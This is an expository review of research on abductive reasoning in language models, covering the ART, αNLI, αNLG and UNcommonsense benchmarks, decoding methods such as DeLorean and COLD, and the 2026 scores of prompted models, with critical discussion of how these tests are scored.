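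Two of their examples show what the disputed questions are like. In one, Sadie is on a huge hike, pushes herself and luckily reaches the peak. Of the 100 judgements, 58 favoured the explanation that she had almost given up midway, and 42 favoured ART's answer, that she wanted to go to the top. In the other, Uncle Jock can't believe he is rich, lives well for a year and is then poor again. ART's answer, that he spent money on extravagant things, got 48 votes, and the explanation that he managed his finances poorly got 52. Both can be true, because spending money on extravagant things is one way of managing finances poorly.

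People tended either to agree almost completely on an αNLI question or to split fairly evenly, with fewer cases in between. Nie and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models of 2020 were right about 90 per cent of the time or more where people agreed most, but mostly less than 60 per cent of the time where people were most divided. Many of the mistakes that kept these models below the human score were on questions that also divided people.

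Nie and colleagues therefore propose comparing a model's probabilities with how people's votes divide. For the hike, a good model would give the two explanations about 58 and 42 per cent. They measured the mismatch on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The second group of people scored 0.04 against the first, and a coin toss scored 0.32. The best model, RoBERTa, scored 0.21, so it was much better at picking the more popular explanation than at estimating its share of the votes.

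These disagreements also limit what a high score can mean. Someone who always gave the answer that most people prefer would get about 89 per cent on the development set. To do much better, a model has to match the answer key even where most people reject it. Fine-tuning might teach it to do that, because the wrong answer is always a sentence that somebody has edited, and BERT's score of 59.5 per cent when given only the explanations shows that the editing leaves some trace. ChaosNLI offers only weak evidence that models learn this. RoBERTa agreed with ART's answers slightly more often than with the majority, 85.3 per cent against 83.7, but another model, ALBERT, agreed very slightly more often with the majority.

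### From fine-tuned models to prompted ones

Accuracy rose quickly once researchers replaced BERT.

| Year of result | System | Practice on ART | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT | fine-tuned | 63.1% |
| 2019 | BERT | fine-tuned | 68.9% |
| 2020 | RoBERTa | fine-tuned | 83.9% |
| 2020 | L2R², built on RoBERTa | fine-tuned | 86.8% |
| 2021 | UNICORN, built on T5 | fine-tuned | 87.3% |
| 2026 | GPT-4o | prompted | 87.2% |
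| 2026 | GPT-5.4 | prompted | 87.2% |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | prompted | 94.0% (50 questions) |

The RoBERTa score comes from the test's public leaderboard, as reported in *L2R2* (Zhu, Pang and colleagues, 2020). The leaderboard listed BERT at 66.75 per cent and people at 92.9 per cent, both slightly different from the original paper's figures. RoBERTa is a masked model like BERT, but it was trained on about ten times as much text. Some of its 17-point lead may be due to the filter, which targeted BERT. Even so, RoBERTa closed most of the gap between BERT and people without a new kind of training objective.

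Zhu and colleagues argued that labelling one explanation true and the other false is the wrong way to teach plausibility, because even an earthquake has a very small probability of having caused the mess in the house. Their method, L2R², instead trains the model to rank all the explanations for a training story, about 13 on average. This raised BERT's accuracy on the development set from 67.75 to 73.3 per cent and RoBERTa's from 85.6 to 88.5.

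In one example, Tili wants to escape from prison, and the attempt ends in capture and punishment. The two possible explanations are that Tili ran for the gate one night and that someone called Doug made a plan. BERT fine-tuned in the usual way gave Doug's plan a probability of 99.8 per cent. When fine-tuned on rankings, the same model gave Tili's run 59 per cent and Doug's plan 41, which favours the correct explanation with a reasonable degree of uncertainty. Since the stories and the original BERT were the same in both cases, BERT's low score in 2019 was partly due to how it had been fine-tuned.

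*UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) introduced UNICORN, a model that combined size with varied training. It starts from a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and trains on six common-sense tests before a final round on αNLI alone. Experiments with a much smaller T5 suggest that the variety added little. Training the smaller model first on the other five tests raised its development score from 77.8 to 79.5 per cent. Lourie and colleagues also tried training it on databases of common-sense facts, and the best of these added half a point. If BERT had struggled because it lacked facts about burglars and tortillas, one might have expected the databases to help more.

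Fine-tuned systems may eventually have outscored people. Wizwand's *SOTA Abductive Natural Language Inference benchmarks and papers with code*, which collects scores from elsewhere, lists a system called UD+-XXL as the best on the leaderboard, with 93.2 per cent. That is 0.3 points above the leaderboard's human score. The page does not explain how the system works, and a lead that small means little on a test with disputed answers. The leaderboard's host, the research institute Ai2, stopped accepting entries in 2025, according to a notice on its *SciTail* page.

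Later models did about as well without fine-tuning on ART, which matters more for the question of next-word prediction. In their survey, Salimi and colleagues gave a range of recent models the αNLI questions with a plain instruction to choose. These models had learned first by next-word prediction and then gone through post-training. GPT-4o, a 2024 version of GPT-4, scored 87.2 per cent, level with the best fine-tuned systems of 2021. In the Qwen2.5 family, scores rose steeply with size, from 65.8 per cent for the model with 3 billion parameters to 75.8 for 7 billion and 83.6 for 72 billion.

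GPT-5.4, a much later model, also scored 87.2 per cent. Salimi and colleagues count this as still below human performance. The gap could equally reflect disagreement over the answers, since 87.2 is close to the 89 per cent that a perfect judge of majority opinion would get on the development set. Salimi and colleagues warn that comparisons with other studies are rough because some of their tests used only part of the original questions.

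*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent scores. It combines 27 existing datasets, ranging from everyday stories to medical diagnosis and computer faults, and tests eight language models on 50 questions from each. On most datasets, including ART, each model answered every question three times directly and three times after writing out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought.

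| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 71.3% | 87.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 65.3% | 74.7% |

The four larger models scored about as well as people did in 2019 (91.4 per cent). Fifty questions are too few to support any finer comparison. Each question is worth two points, so the six-point gap between GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash is only three questions. A model that gets 47 out of 50 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 84 to 98 per cent. The paper gives smaller margins of error, but they only measure how much a model's score varied when it answered the same 50 questions again. The comparison with people is also approximate, because the human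 score comes from the full test set.

None of the eight models is among the strongest public ones of late 2026, so these scores are a conservative guide to what language models can do. However, the scores could be inflated if the models' training text includes questions from ART, which has been on the web since 2019.

Writing out the reasoning made little difference to three of the larger models, but it improved the scores of all four small models by between 6 and 16 percentage points. The largest gain, from 71.3 to 87.3 per cent for Qwen 3.5 4B, may be inflated. The small Qwen models often failed to follow the chain-of-thought instructions, and the scores count only the answers they completed. If they failed more often on harder questions, the scores would overstate their accuracy.

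A small model that does much better after writing out its reasoning already had most of what it needed to answer, but didn't use it when it had to answer immediately. GPT-4 and Llama improved in a similar way on the reversed Winograd schemas after one worked example. This suggests that the models have trouble using knowledge rather than learning it. But they have all been through post-training, which may have taught them to reason in writing, so we would need scores for base models to tell how much next-word prediction contributed.

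AbductionBench also includes Jev, a system from TypeSafe AI that takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a choice with probabilities, but writes no text. It scored 86.7 per cent on ART, better than any of the four small models answering directly. TypeSafe AI has not published how Jev works or what it was trained on, so we can't draw conclusions about training from its score. But the score does show that a system can do well on αNLI without being able to put an explanation into words.

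In another version of the ART questions, which let a model select more than one explanation, the average share of exactly right answers dropped from about 84 to 75 per cent. A model choosing one of two sentences only has to judge which is better, but here it has to decide whether each is good enough. Some of the drop is surely real error. But in the original 2019 analysis, more than a fifth of ART's wrong answers made a sensible story, and a model that accepts both explanations of Uncle Jock's poverty has not obviously made a mistake.

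## Writing the missing explanation: αNLG and the argument from word order

In αNLG, a model gets the first and last sentences of a story from ART and writes a sentence that explains how one led to the other. It gets no candidate explanations to choose from, so for Jenny's story it has to come up with the burglar on its own.

### The 2019 result

Bhagavatula and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on ART's training set, which contains about 72,000 plausible explanations, and had it write new ones for the test stories. Crowd workers then judged whether each explanation accounted for the two observations. They accepted 42.3 per cent of GPT-2's explanations and 96.0 per cent of those written by people.

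To supply background knowledge, the researchers added COMET, a language model trained on a large collection of if-then facts about everyday events. Given an event, COMET produces nine kinds of inference, such as why someone did it, what they had to do first and how other people will react. In Choi's example, Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches. COMET infers that he wants to start a fire and probably needed to get a lighter first.

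Adding COMET to GPT-2 made little difference. When the researchers put COMET's inferences in front of the story as ordinary phrases, acceptance fell to 38.3 per cent. When they fed GPT-2 COMET's internal representations of the inferences instead, acceptance rose to 44.6 per cent. This was the best result for any model in the paper, 2.3 points above GPT-2 alone and 51 points below people.

GPT-2 did not necessarily have all the knowledge it needed already. COMET deals with one observation at a time. It can suggest what people tend to do after leaving for work and what tends to come before finding a mess, but GPT-2 still has to find the event that connects the two.

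### Past and future, before and after

Choi argues that everyday inference is more like producing a sentence than choosing from a list. When people look at a drawing of two monsters running through a tunnel, they see at once that one is chasing the other, without first considering and rejecting the idea that the monsters are running backwards or standing on one foot. She concludes that language models, which write word by word, are a promising basis for this kind of inference. The trouble, in her view, is that they learn to produce text in one direction, usually left to right, whereas explaining an event may require reasoning from the past and the future together.

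*Back to the Future* (Qin, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020), which Choi co-wrote, puts the point more strongly, describing left-to-right models as "incapable of conditioning on future constraints".

In Jenny's story, for example, a model given only her morning will continue with something likely, such as a busy day at the office. In terms of the Bayes formula, it samples from P(h | O₁), the probability of an explanation given the beginning. The other factor, P(O₂ | O₁, h), depends on the mess, which the model has not yet been given.

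But the argument confuses the order of the text with the order of events. A next-word predictor conditions on whatever comes earlier in the text, and writers often put the effect first. "The house was a mess because" is an ordinary way to begin a sentence, and a news report usually opens with the crash and gives the cause some paragraphs later. A model trained on such text gets plenty of practice at going from effects to causes.

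The 2019 experiment had already dealt with word order. Bhagavatula and colleagues gave GPT-2 the beginning, then the ending, then a marker to start the explanation. People still rejected more than half of its explanations, even though the ending was in its input before it generated a word, so the failures weren't caused by the ending coming too late.

The argument is stronger for models without fine-tuning, the case that Choi and *Back to the Future* mainly address. A model that has seen no examples of the task may not be able to use an ending that comes before the middle. The researchers also tried GPT-2 without fine-tuning, giving it both observations followed by "Because". They collected no human ratings of its sentences, but these had much less in common with human explanations than the fine-tuned model's did.

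### How DeLorean works

Choi's colleagues designed an algorithm called DeLorean to get around the problem, naming it after the time-travelling car in *Back to the Future*. It uses a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and leaves all of them unchanged. DeLorean writes a draft explanation, measures how well it predicts the ending, and adjusts it.

Words are hard to adjust gradually, because there is nothing halfway between "boss" and "burglar". DeLorean therefore represents each position in the draft by a list of scores, one for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary. A higher score means a higher probability, so a position can be 60 per cent "boss" and 40 per cent "burglar", and small changes to the scores can shift the balance. GPT-2 reads such a position as a blend of the words in those proportions.

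GPT-2 writes a first draft by continuing the beginning of the story for 15 tokens in the usual way. DeLorean keeps the scores from this draft. They reflect only the beginning, so the draft might well be about Jenny's boss.

Next comes the backward pass. Write h̃ for the draft in its soft form. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log P(O_2\mid O_1,\tilde h)$$

This is the ordinary next-word loss, added up over the words of the ending. During training, a procedure called backpropagation works out how to change the model's parameters to lower the loss. DeLorean uses the same procedure to change the draft instead. If s is the list of scores at one position, the new list is

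$$s^{\text{back}}=s-\lambda\,\nabla_{s}\mathcal{L}$$

The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and λ (0.0003 here) keeps the step small. If "burglar" makes the mess easier to predict than "boss" does, the score of "burglar" goes up. DeLorean makes 20 of these updates in each backward pass.

Adjusting the scores this way can make a sentence ungrammatical, because the loss rewards only prediction of the ending. The forward pass corrects for this. GPT-2 goes through the draft from left to right and works out, at each position, which words would follow naturally from the beginning and the draft so far. DeLorean then mixes the two sets of scores:

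$$s^{\text{new}}=0.88\,s^{\text{forward}}+0.12\,s^{\text{back}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forward pass gives "boss" 5 and "burglar" 4, while the backward pass gives "boss" 3 and "burglar" 12. The mixed scores are 4.76 for "boss" and 4.96 for "burglar", which puts "burglar" slightly ahead. The mixed scores also become part of the context for the next position, so GPT-2 can continue with words that suit a burglar.

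DeLorean repeats the two passes 20 times and keeps one sentence from each round as a candidate explanation. It ranks the candidates with BERT, which was originally trained in part to predict whether one passage follows another. BERT scores how well the ending follows the beginning plus the explanation, and how well the explanation plus the ending follow the beginning. DeLorean outputs the candidate with the highest total score.

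### What the ratings show

Crowd workers rated explanations for 100 test stories on a four-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. "Best of 20" means GPT-2 wrote 20 explanations and BERT ranked them the same way as for DeLorean.

| System | Fits the beginning | Fits the ending | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ending placed first | 0.233 | 0.103 | 0.108 |
| GPT-2, beginning only, best of 20 | 0.478 | 0.208 | 0.195 |
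| GPT-2, ending placed first, best of 20 | 0.474 | 0.238 | 0.236 |
| DeLorean | 0.522 | 0.325 | 0.297 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on ART | 0.510 | 0.375 | 0.314 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on ART, with COMET | 0.466 | 0.342 | 0.286 |
| People | 0.879 | 0.823 | 0.783 |

DeLorean scored 0.297 for fitting both observations, against 0.236 for the best other system without fine-tuning. Its biggest advantage was in fitting the ending, which is the purpose of the backward pass. It nearly matched fine-tuned GPT-2 without any examples of the task, but all the systems scored far below people.

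The advantage looks smaller in direct comparisons. Workers saw DeLorean's explanation next to one from the best-of-20 baseline that was given the ending first. They preferred DeLorean's 27 per cent of the time and the baseline's 23 per cent, and rated the two equal in the remaining half. When the alternative was written by a person, they preferred DeLorean's explanation 3 per cent of the time and the person's 86 per cent.

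Ranking also seems to have contributed more than the backward pass. With the ending placed first, choosing the best of 20 explanations raised plain GPT-2's score from 0.108 to 0.236, a gain of 0.128. DeLorean added another 0.061, and in preliminary tests it did not perform well without ranking either. So a good part of the improvement came from generating several explanations and using BERT, which is not a next-word predictor, to pick one.

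### Putting the ending first

If word order were the main obstacle, moving the ending to the front should help a lot. The two best-of-20 rows in the table test this, since both use the same GPT-2 and the same ranking. Putting the ending first raised the rating only from 0.195 to 0.236. *Back to the Future* also describes the effect of this change as minor. (DeLorean itself includes it, so its score does not come from the backward pass alone.)

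This result doesn't show that GPT-2 was unable to use the ending in any position, because the researchers had placed an end-of-text marker between the ending and the beginning. GPT-2's developers had used that marker in training to separate unrelated documents, so the model had learned that the text before it has little to do with the text after it. The marker therefore probably discouraged GPT-2 from using the ending.

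The fine-tuned model is a better test. It received the ending and the beginning in the same order as the plain version and also wrote from left to right. Fine-tuning nearly tripled its rating, from 0.108 to 0.314, apparently without any ranking. It was trained to predict the next word of explanations that came after both observations. So next-word training can teach a model to use the ending if the ending comes before the explanation in the training text. This small model still wasn't good at explaining, but the remaining gap, from 0.314 to 0.783, must come from something other than word order.

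### The cost of waiting for a burglar

A model that reads only the beginning can still find the right explanation by trial and error. It writes a possible next event, checks how well the event predicts the ending, and tries again if the fit is poor. Each check takes little computation, because the model can compute P(O₂ | O₁, h) directly once it has an explanation h. Most of the computation goes into generating explanations until a good one turns up.

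Suppose that, after reading about Jenny's morning, a model writes about an intruder once in every 1,000 attempts. It will need 1,000 samples on average to produce one. If the acceptable explanations have a combined prior probability of p, the average number of samples is 1/p. Even after 1,000 samples, there is a 37 per cent chance that no intruder has appeared, and it takes about 3,000 to reduce that to 5 per cent. With 20 samples, as in the best-of-20 baselines, the chance of getting at least one intruder is 2 per cent.

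This problem is worst where explanations matter most. Peirce's schema starts from a surprising fact, which here means an ending that is improbable given the beginning. If some likely event made the mess probable, the mess would not be surprising. So whatever explains a surprising ending must have been unlikely given the beginning, and a model that samples explanations from the beginning alone will rarely generate it.

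Putting the ending in the prompt as well avoids most of this computation, provided that the model can use it. A model that has read about the mess might suggest an intruder in one attempt out of two instead of one in a thousand. The question is how to get a model to use the ending well.

### Steering the whole sentence, or training for it

In *COLD Decoding*, Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022) extended DeLorean's approach. Their method, COLD, also represents the explanation by soft scores and leaves the language model unchanged. It combines the requirements on the explanation into one number, the energy, which is lower when the explanation meets them better. For αNLG, the explanation should read naturally after the beginning, make the ending probable, get a high score from a second model that processes text from right to left, and contain important words from the ending that are not in the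 beginning.

COLD then repeats the update

$$s\leftarrow s-\eta\,\nabla_s E+\text{noise}$$

where E is the energy and η the step size. The noise is large at first, so that the draft can move between quite different explanations, and then shrinks to let it settle. After 2,000 updates, COLD turns the scores into words. At each position it takes the words that GPT-2 considers most likely to come next and picks the one with the highest soft score.

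Crowd workers rated explanations for 200 stories on a five-point scale. For overall coherence, COLD got 2.96 and DeLorean 2.87, only slightly higher than the 2.70 for a version of GPT-2 that ignored the ending. The researchers also removed COLD's requirements one at a time on a smaller set of stories. Its rating fell most, from 2.83 to 2.69, without the reward for reusing the ending's words, and only to 2.77 without the requirement to make the ending probable. Some of COLD's success may therefore come from mentioning things in the ending, which is easier than explaining them.

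COLD was also slow, taking about 34 seconds per sample on the related task of rewriting story endings. One update takes more computation than writing and checking a short sentence, so for an explanation with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, trial and error would take less computation on average than 2,000 updates. COLD has the advantage for much rarer explanations because the number of updates stays the same however rare they are, though 2,000 updates may not reach a good one.

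DeLorean and COLD start from scratch with every story. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, instead did the heavy computation in advance, training a model on a set of stories so that it could write a suitable middle for a new story in a single attempt. This amortises the computation, meaning that it spreads the work of training over many later uses.

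In one of their examples, a cat is hungry at the beginning and sleepy and no longer hungry at the end. In between, it ate a mouse. To sample such middles in the right proportions, a model would need the total probability of the story over every possible middle, and Pachet and Roy proved that this kind of sum is intractable in general.

Hu and colleagues avoided computing the total by training on ratios. If the original model gives the story with the mouse twice the probability of the story with a bowl of milk, the new model should write about the mouse twice as often. During training, they compared sentences with versions that stopped a few words earlier, and adjusted the new model until the ratio of its probabilities for the two matched the ratio of the original model's scores. The total is the same for both, so it cancels out of the ratio. Matching proportions also keeps the new model from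 settling on one explanation, as it might if training rewarded only the highest score.

They tested this on the stories from which ART's beginnings and endings come. The model saw the first three sentences and the last, and had to write the fourth. All the systems were based on a version of GPT-2 that already knew this kind of story from fine-tuning. GPT-4 rated the results on 100 new stories:

| Method | Average rating by GPT-4 | Similarity to the original sentence |
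|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 2.4 | 0.081 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on 900 stories | 2.7 | 0.094 |
| Training on ratios with the same 900 stories | 3.4 | 0.184 |

The extra training used the original model's scores as its reward, so it added no outside judgement of what makes a good story. As Hu and colleagues point out, their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge. Before this training, GPT-2 could apparently distinguish a good middle from a bad one when given the complete story, but it seldom wrote a good one itself. This supports the claim that a model can learn what it needs from next-word prediction and still fail to use it when writing. The test was small, and the paper gives no human ratings for it.

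The new model still wrote from left to right, one token at a time. Hu and colleagues put the beginning and end of the story in its prompt and changed how likely it was to choose each word. Their result therefore counts against the idea that left-to-right writing is itself the obstacle. It also suggests that ordinary next-word training may be a slow way to learn this skill, since 900 examples of it helped much less. Fine-tuning on ART uses many more examples, so the comparison is only weak evidence about what next-word training can do with plenty of data.

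### Prompted models in 2026

By 2026 researchers could get good explanations from general-purpose models by asking for them. In their survey *Wiring the 'Why'*, Salimi and colleagues benchmarked 11 models on nine datasets. Five datasets tested selection and seven tested generation, with three, including ART, used for both. They gave every model the same instructions for a given task. They also set the models to choose the most probable word each time, which removes most of the randomness from the answers.

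For αNLG, Salimi and colleagues used 300 stories from ART. They gave the models the beginning and ending of each story and asked for one short, plain sentence that could come between them, without repeating them or adding background details. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, then judged whether each explanation validly linked the beginning and ending, and compared it with one that a person had written for the same story. It could also rate the two as equally good or equally bad, and the researchers recorded these ties separately from wins.

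| Model | Valid explanation | Preferred to the human explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.6% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.0% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 71.3% |

The best models beat the human explanation about 71 per cent of the time. A language model judged 94 per cent of their explanations valid, which is close to the 96 per cent that people achieved in 2019, although human judges rated those earlier explanations.

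These results largely refute the claim that left-to-right models can't take the ending into account. The Qwen and Llama models write from left to right, as GPT-2 did, with the ending in the prompt and no backward pass or ranking. Size clearly helps, since validity rises from 64.6 to 90.0 per cent within the Qwen2.5 family. As with the αNLI scores, though, post-training may account for some of the success.

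A second study from 2026 seems to show the opposite. In AbductionBench, Salimi and colleagues also had their eight models write explanations for ART stories. Averaged over the models, with and without a chain of thought, only 38.2 per cent of the written explanations were correct, compared with 84.5 per cent of answers when the models chose between two explanations.

### Why the scores conflict

The very small models in AbductionBench pull its average down. Gemma 4 E2B got 26.7 per cent when answering directly, while the much larger Qwen 3.5 27B got 52.7 per cent with a chain of thought. But weak models can't be the only reason the average is low, because even the weakest model in the survey wrote valid explanations for 64.6 per cent of its stories.

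The bigger difference is what the judges had to decide. In AbductionBench, the language model gpt-oss-120b compared each answer with a single reference explanation and marked it correct or incorrect. Suppose the reference for Jenny's story is that a burglar broke in, and a model writes that a neighbour's dog climbed through the window. A judge checking for a match should mark this incorrect, while a judge asked whether it explains the mess should accept it.

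Matching a reference can be hard even for a perfect explainer. Imagine that 50 per cent of people would blame Jenny's mess on a burglar, 30 per cent on a dog and 20 per cent on the wind. If one person writes the reference and another writes the answer, they agree with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Many stories in ART allow less variety than this made-up example, but it shows that a score of 38 per cent need not mean that 62 per cent of the explanations are bad. A human score would have shown how much of the shortfall is due to the marking, but Salimi and colleagues give none for this task.

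The older automatic measures have the same weakness in a cruder form, because they score an answer by how closely it resembles human explanations. BLEU-4 is based on short runs of the same words, ROUGE-L on words in the same order, and BERTScore on words with similar meanings.

| Writer | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Accepted as an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with COMET, 2019 | 3.0 | 22.9 | 48.5 | 44.6% (human judges) |
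| GPT-5.4, 2026 | 3.8 | 19.7 | 55.3 | 94.0% (model as judge) |
| People, 2019 | 8.3 | 30.4 | 53.3 | 96.0% (human judges) |

The two studies used different samples of stories, so small differences mean little. But acceptance more than doubled between GPT-2 and GPT-5.4, while ROUGE-L fell. Even people's explanations scored only 8.3 out of 100 on BLEU-4, because people usually word the same idea differently.

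Preference scores have problems too. The crowd workers who wrote the human explanations in ART earned seven cents for each one and were not asked for the best possible explanation. Adversarial filtering may also have left a weaker set, because some of the explanations it kept are odd, such as the statement that Sadie wanted to go to the top. If the 2026 studies took their references from the filtered development and test sets, as seems likely, this would have affected both scores, because a model's explanation would be more likely to be preferred to the reference but less likely to match it.

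A language model acting as judge may also favour the way language models write. For another dataset in the survey, which asks for explanations of unlikely outcomes, Salimi and colleagues told the judge not to reward length, polish or an AI-like style. The instructions for ART contain no such warning. The request for short, plain sentences should have limited any such bias, but the 71 per cent would be more convincing if it came from a panel of human judges. Salimi and colleagues also checked random samples of the AbductionBench judge's verdicts and revised its instructions, but did not systematically measure its accuracy.

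The validity score is the most relevant of these measures to whether a model can explain an everyday event, since it allows for more than one good answer. Salimi and colleagues conclude from AbductionBench's fall from 84.5 to 38.2 per cent that proposing an explanation is harder than recognising one. That may be true in general, but the ART scores are weak evidence for it. A model that guesses gets half of the two-way choices right and almost none of the written answers, and a written answer can be marked wrong because the reference gives a different cause. When the survey scored written answers for validity, GPT-5.4 did better at writing than at choosing. It wrote a valid explanation for 94.0 per cent of its stories and chose the official answer for 87.2 per cent.

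## Unlikely outcomes and invented worlds

A model that blames a burglar for Jenny's messy house may have worked out what would explain the mess, or it may have produced a sentence that is common in stories about open windows and messy houses. Next-word training rewards likely text, and the most likely sentence may not be the best explanation. In everyday stories the two are usually the same, so a good score on αNLG doesn't show whether a model is inferring explanations or producing likely text.

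The most likely next event and the most probable explanation differ when the outcome is strange. Suppose Cameron tries sushi for the first time and dislikes it, but wants to stay and eat more. "Cameron pushed the plate away" is a natural next sentence after the beginning. "Cameron's partner had been looking forward to sharing the meal" is less natural, but it explains why Cameron stays. In this example, with invented numbers, the first event has a probability of 0.2 given the beginning and the second 0.01. The chance of Cameron wanting more sushi is 0.001 after pushing the plate away and 0.1 with an eager partner. The products in the Bayes formula are 0.0002 and 0.001, so the partner is five times as probable an explanation. A model that favors common sentences would still write about the plate, because pushing it away is 20 times as likely as a next event.

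### Explaining improbable outcomes

Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023) collected strange outcomes like Cameron's for *UNcommonsense Reasoning* by reusing the wrong answers from older multiple-choice tests. One test consists of four-sentence stories with two possible endings, and they kept the wrong ending. Another has questions about social situations with three possible answers. For these, they used GPT-3 to pick the less likely of the two wrong answers and GPT-4 to write additional improbable ones. They then dropped outcomes that GPT-4 rated as likely or that most crowd workers thought impossible. The resulting dataset, UNcommonsense, contains 20,947 situations, each with an improbable outcome.

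Crowd workers, paid 15 dollars an hour, wrote roughly 41,700 explanations. In one item, Kai buys a Kindle and uses it all the time, then wants to return it and read only paper books. A worker explained that Kai's free trial of the e-books had run out, that Kai didn't think they were worth paying for, and that it wasn't too late to return the device.

Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate how likely each outcome was, on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave a 1 or 2 to only 20.8 per cent of the endings in αNLG, compared with 70.6 per cent of the UNcommonsense outcomes that came from short stories. So most of the endings in αNLG are fairly likely from the start, and an ordinary sentence will often explain them.

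GPT-4 then wrote its own explanations after seeing three examples. For 500 outcomes of each type, crowd workers compared a GPT-4 explanation with one from another source. The table shows how often they preferred each explanation, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| GPT-4's explanation against | Social situations | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| A crowd worker's | GPT-4 32.4%, other 30.8% | GPT-4 42.6%, other 19.2% |
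| A crowd worker's, with details added by GPT-4 | GPT-4 20.0%, other 43.2% | GPT-4 23.0%, other 28.4% |
| GPT-4's own, with details added by GPT-4 | GPT-4 21.2%, other 33.8% | GPT-4 28.2%, other 26.4% |

In one of the stories, a band starts to play and the power fails, yet people then dance in a well-lit room. A crowd worker wrote that they suddenly found the light switch. Finding a switch is ordinary, but it doesn't explain how the switch would help in a power cut. In GPT-4's version, someone in the audience lit the room with a powerful torch while the band played acoustically, which explains every detail but is far-fetched. GPT-4 also reworked the crowd worker's idea so that the band's manager found the circuit breaker.

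Here a person gave the ordinary explanation, while GPT-4 made the opposite mistake and wrote an unusual one. A model that perfectly predicted what crowd workers write would also write about the light switch. More accurate prediction therefore leads to better explanations only if those people explain things well, or if the prompt leads the model to predict what a better writer would write.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that people contribute a wider range of ideas and GPT-4 contributes detail. The judges' preference for the combined explanations fits this, but they may simply have liked the extra detail. The combined explanations averaged about 78 tokens, compared with 38 for GPT-4's own explanations of the stories and 26 for its explanations of the social situations. The direct evidence that people's ideas were more varied is weak, since people scored 1.29 and GPT-4 1.26 on a measure of how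 much explanations differ in meaning.

One result does hint at a bias towards common text. On the social situations, the combined explanation was at least as good as GPT-4's in 77 per cent of comparisons when the outcome was rated 2 for likelihood, and in 91 per cent when it was rated 1. Starting from a person's idea seemed to help most with the least likely outcomes. But on the stories the rise was only from 72 to 76 per cent, and these figures come from a small sample.

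### Practising on the model's own sentences

Zhao and colleagues suspected that teacher forcing makes small models worse at explaining because it gives them no practice at recovering from their own bad starts.

They tried two remedies on a version of GPT-2, using GPT-4 as the teacher. In the first, GPT-2 writes the opening tokens of an explanation, GPT-4 finishes it, and GPT-2 trains on the result. GPT-2's share gets longer with each round. The second needs only a fixed set of GPT-4's explanations. It raises the probability of GPT-4's explanation and lowers that of the one GPT-2 has just written, with a penalty to keep the model from changing too much.

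Crowd workers compared the results with GPT-4's own explanations, using 100 outcomes of each type. On the stories, GPT-2 won 6 per cent of the comparisons and lost 72 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. It won 17 per cent and lost 67 per cent with the method in which GPT-4 finishes its sentences, and won 12 per cent and lost 64 per cent with the second method. On the social situations, the second method raised losses from 49 to 57 per cent. On αNLG, both methods cut losses from 67 to 63 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance with so few comparisons.

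These results give only mild support to the idea that teacher forcing was limiting GPT-2. The method in which GPT-4 finishes the sentences also supplies new text in every round from a model that writes much better, which could help regardless of teacher forcing. LLaMA 7B, a newer and larger model, lost less often after ordinary fine-tuning than GPT-2 did with either remedy, losing 52 per cent of the comparisons on the stories and 37 per cent on the social situations.

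### Strange outcomes in 2026

In their 2026 survey, Salimi and colleagues had several models explain 200 outcomes from UNcommonsense and used a language model as the judge. The judge preferred GPT-4o's explanation to the crowd worker's 56.0 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4's 84.0 per cent of the time. Against stronger explanations that combined a crowd worker's idea with details from GPT-4, the judge preferred GPT-4o's 33.0 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4's 61.5 per cent of the time.

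The same two models were less than four points apart on ART's everyday stories, so the difference between them is much easier to see with unlikely outcomes.

AbductionBench, in which a judge compares each answer with a reference, supports the same conclusion. Salimi and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Luna's explanations of UNcommonsense outcomes were correct 78.7 per cent of the time. The average for all eight models was 60.7 per cent, well above the 38.2 per cent for written explanations on ART. Scores are probably higher on UNcommonsense because a strange outcome has fewer good explanations, so a model is more likely to give the one in the reference.

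A model that only wrote the most common sentence about disliking sushi could not beat people at explaining why someone who dislikes it wants more. The simplest version of the worry is therefore wrong about the best models of 2026. But strange behaviour also has common explanations, such as not wanting to disappoint a partner, and explaining Kai's change of mind requires knowing about free trials and return periods. A model could therefore fail on UNcommonsense because it lacks such knowledge, or succeed because it has read a similar story.

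### A world of dalpists

Researchers can remove background knowledge from the test by inventing a world and supplying every fact about it. Sun and Saparov (2025) did this in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* because they thought that tests like ART mix up knowing everyday facts with reasoning from them. Supplying the facts also removes one reason for people to disagree about the right answer. In *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026) give the example of deciding whether to bring a gift to a birthday party when nobody has given any instructions about gifts. Two people can both reason correctly and reach opposite answers because they hold different beliefs about parties.

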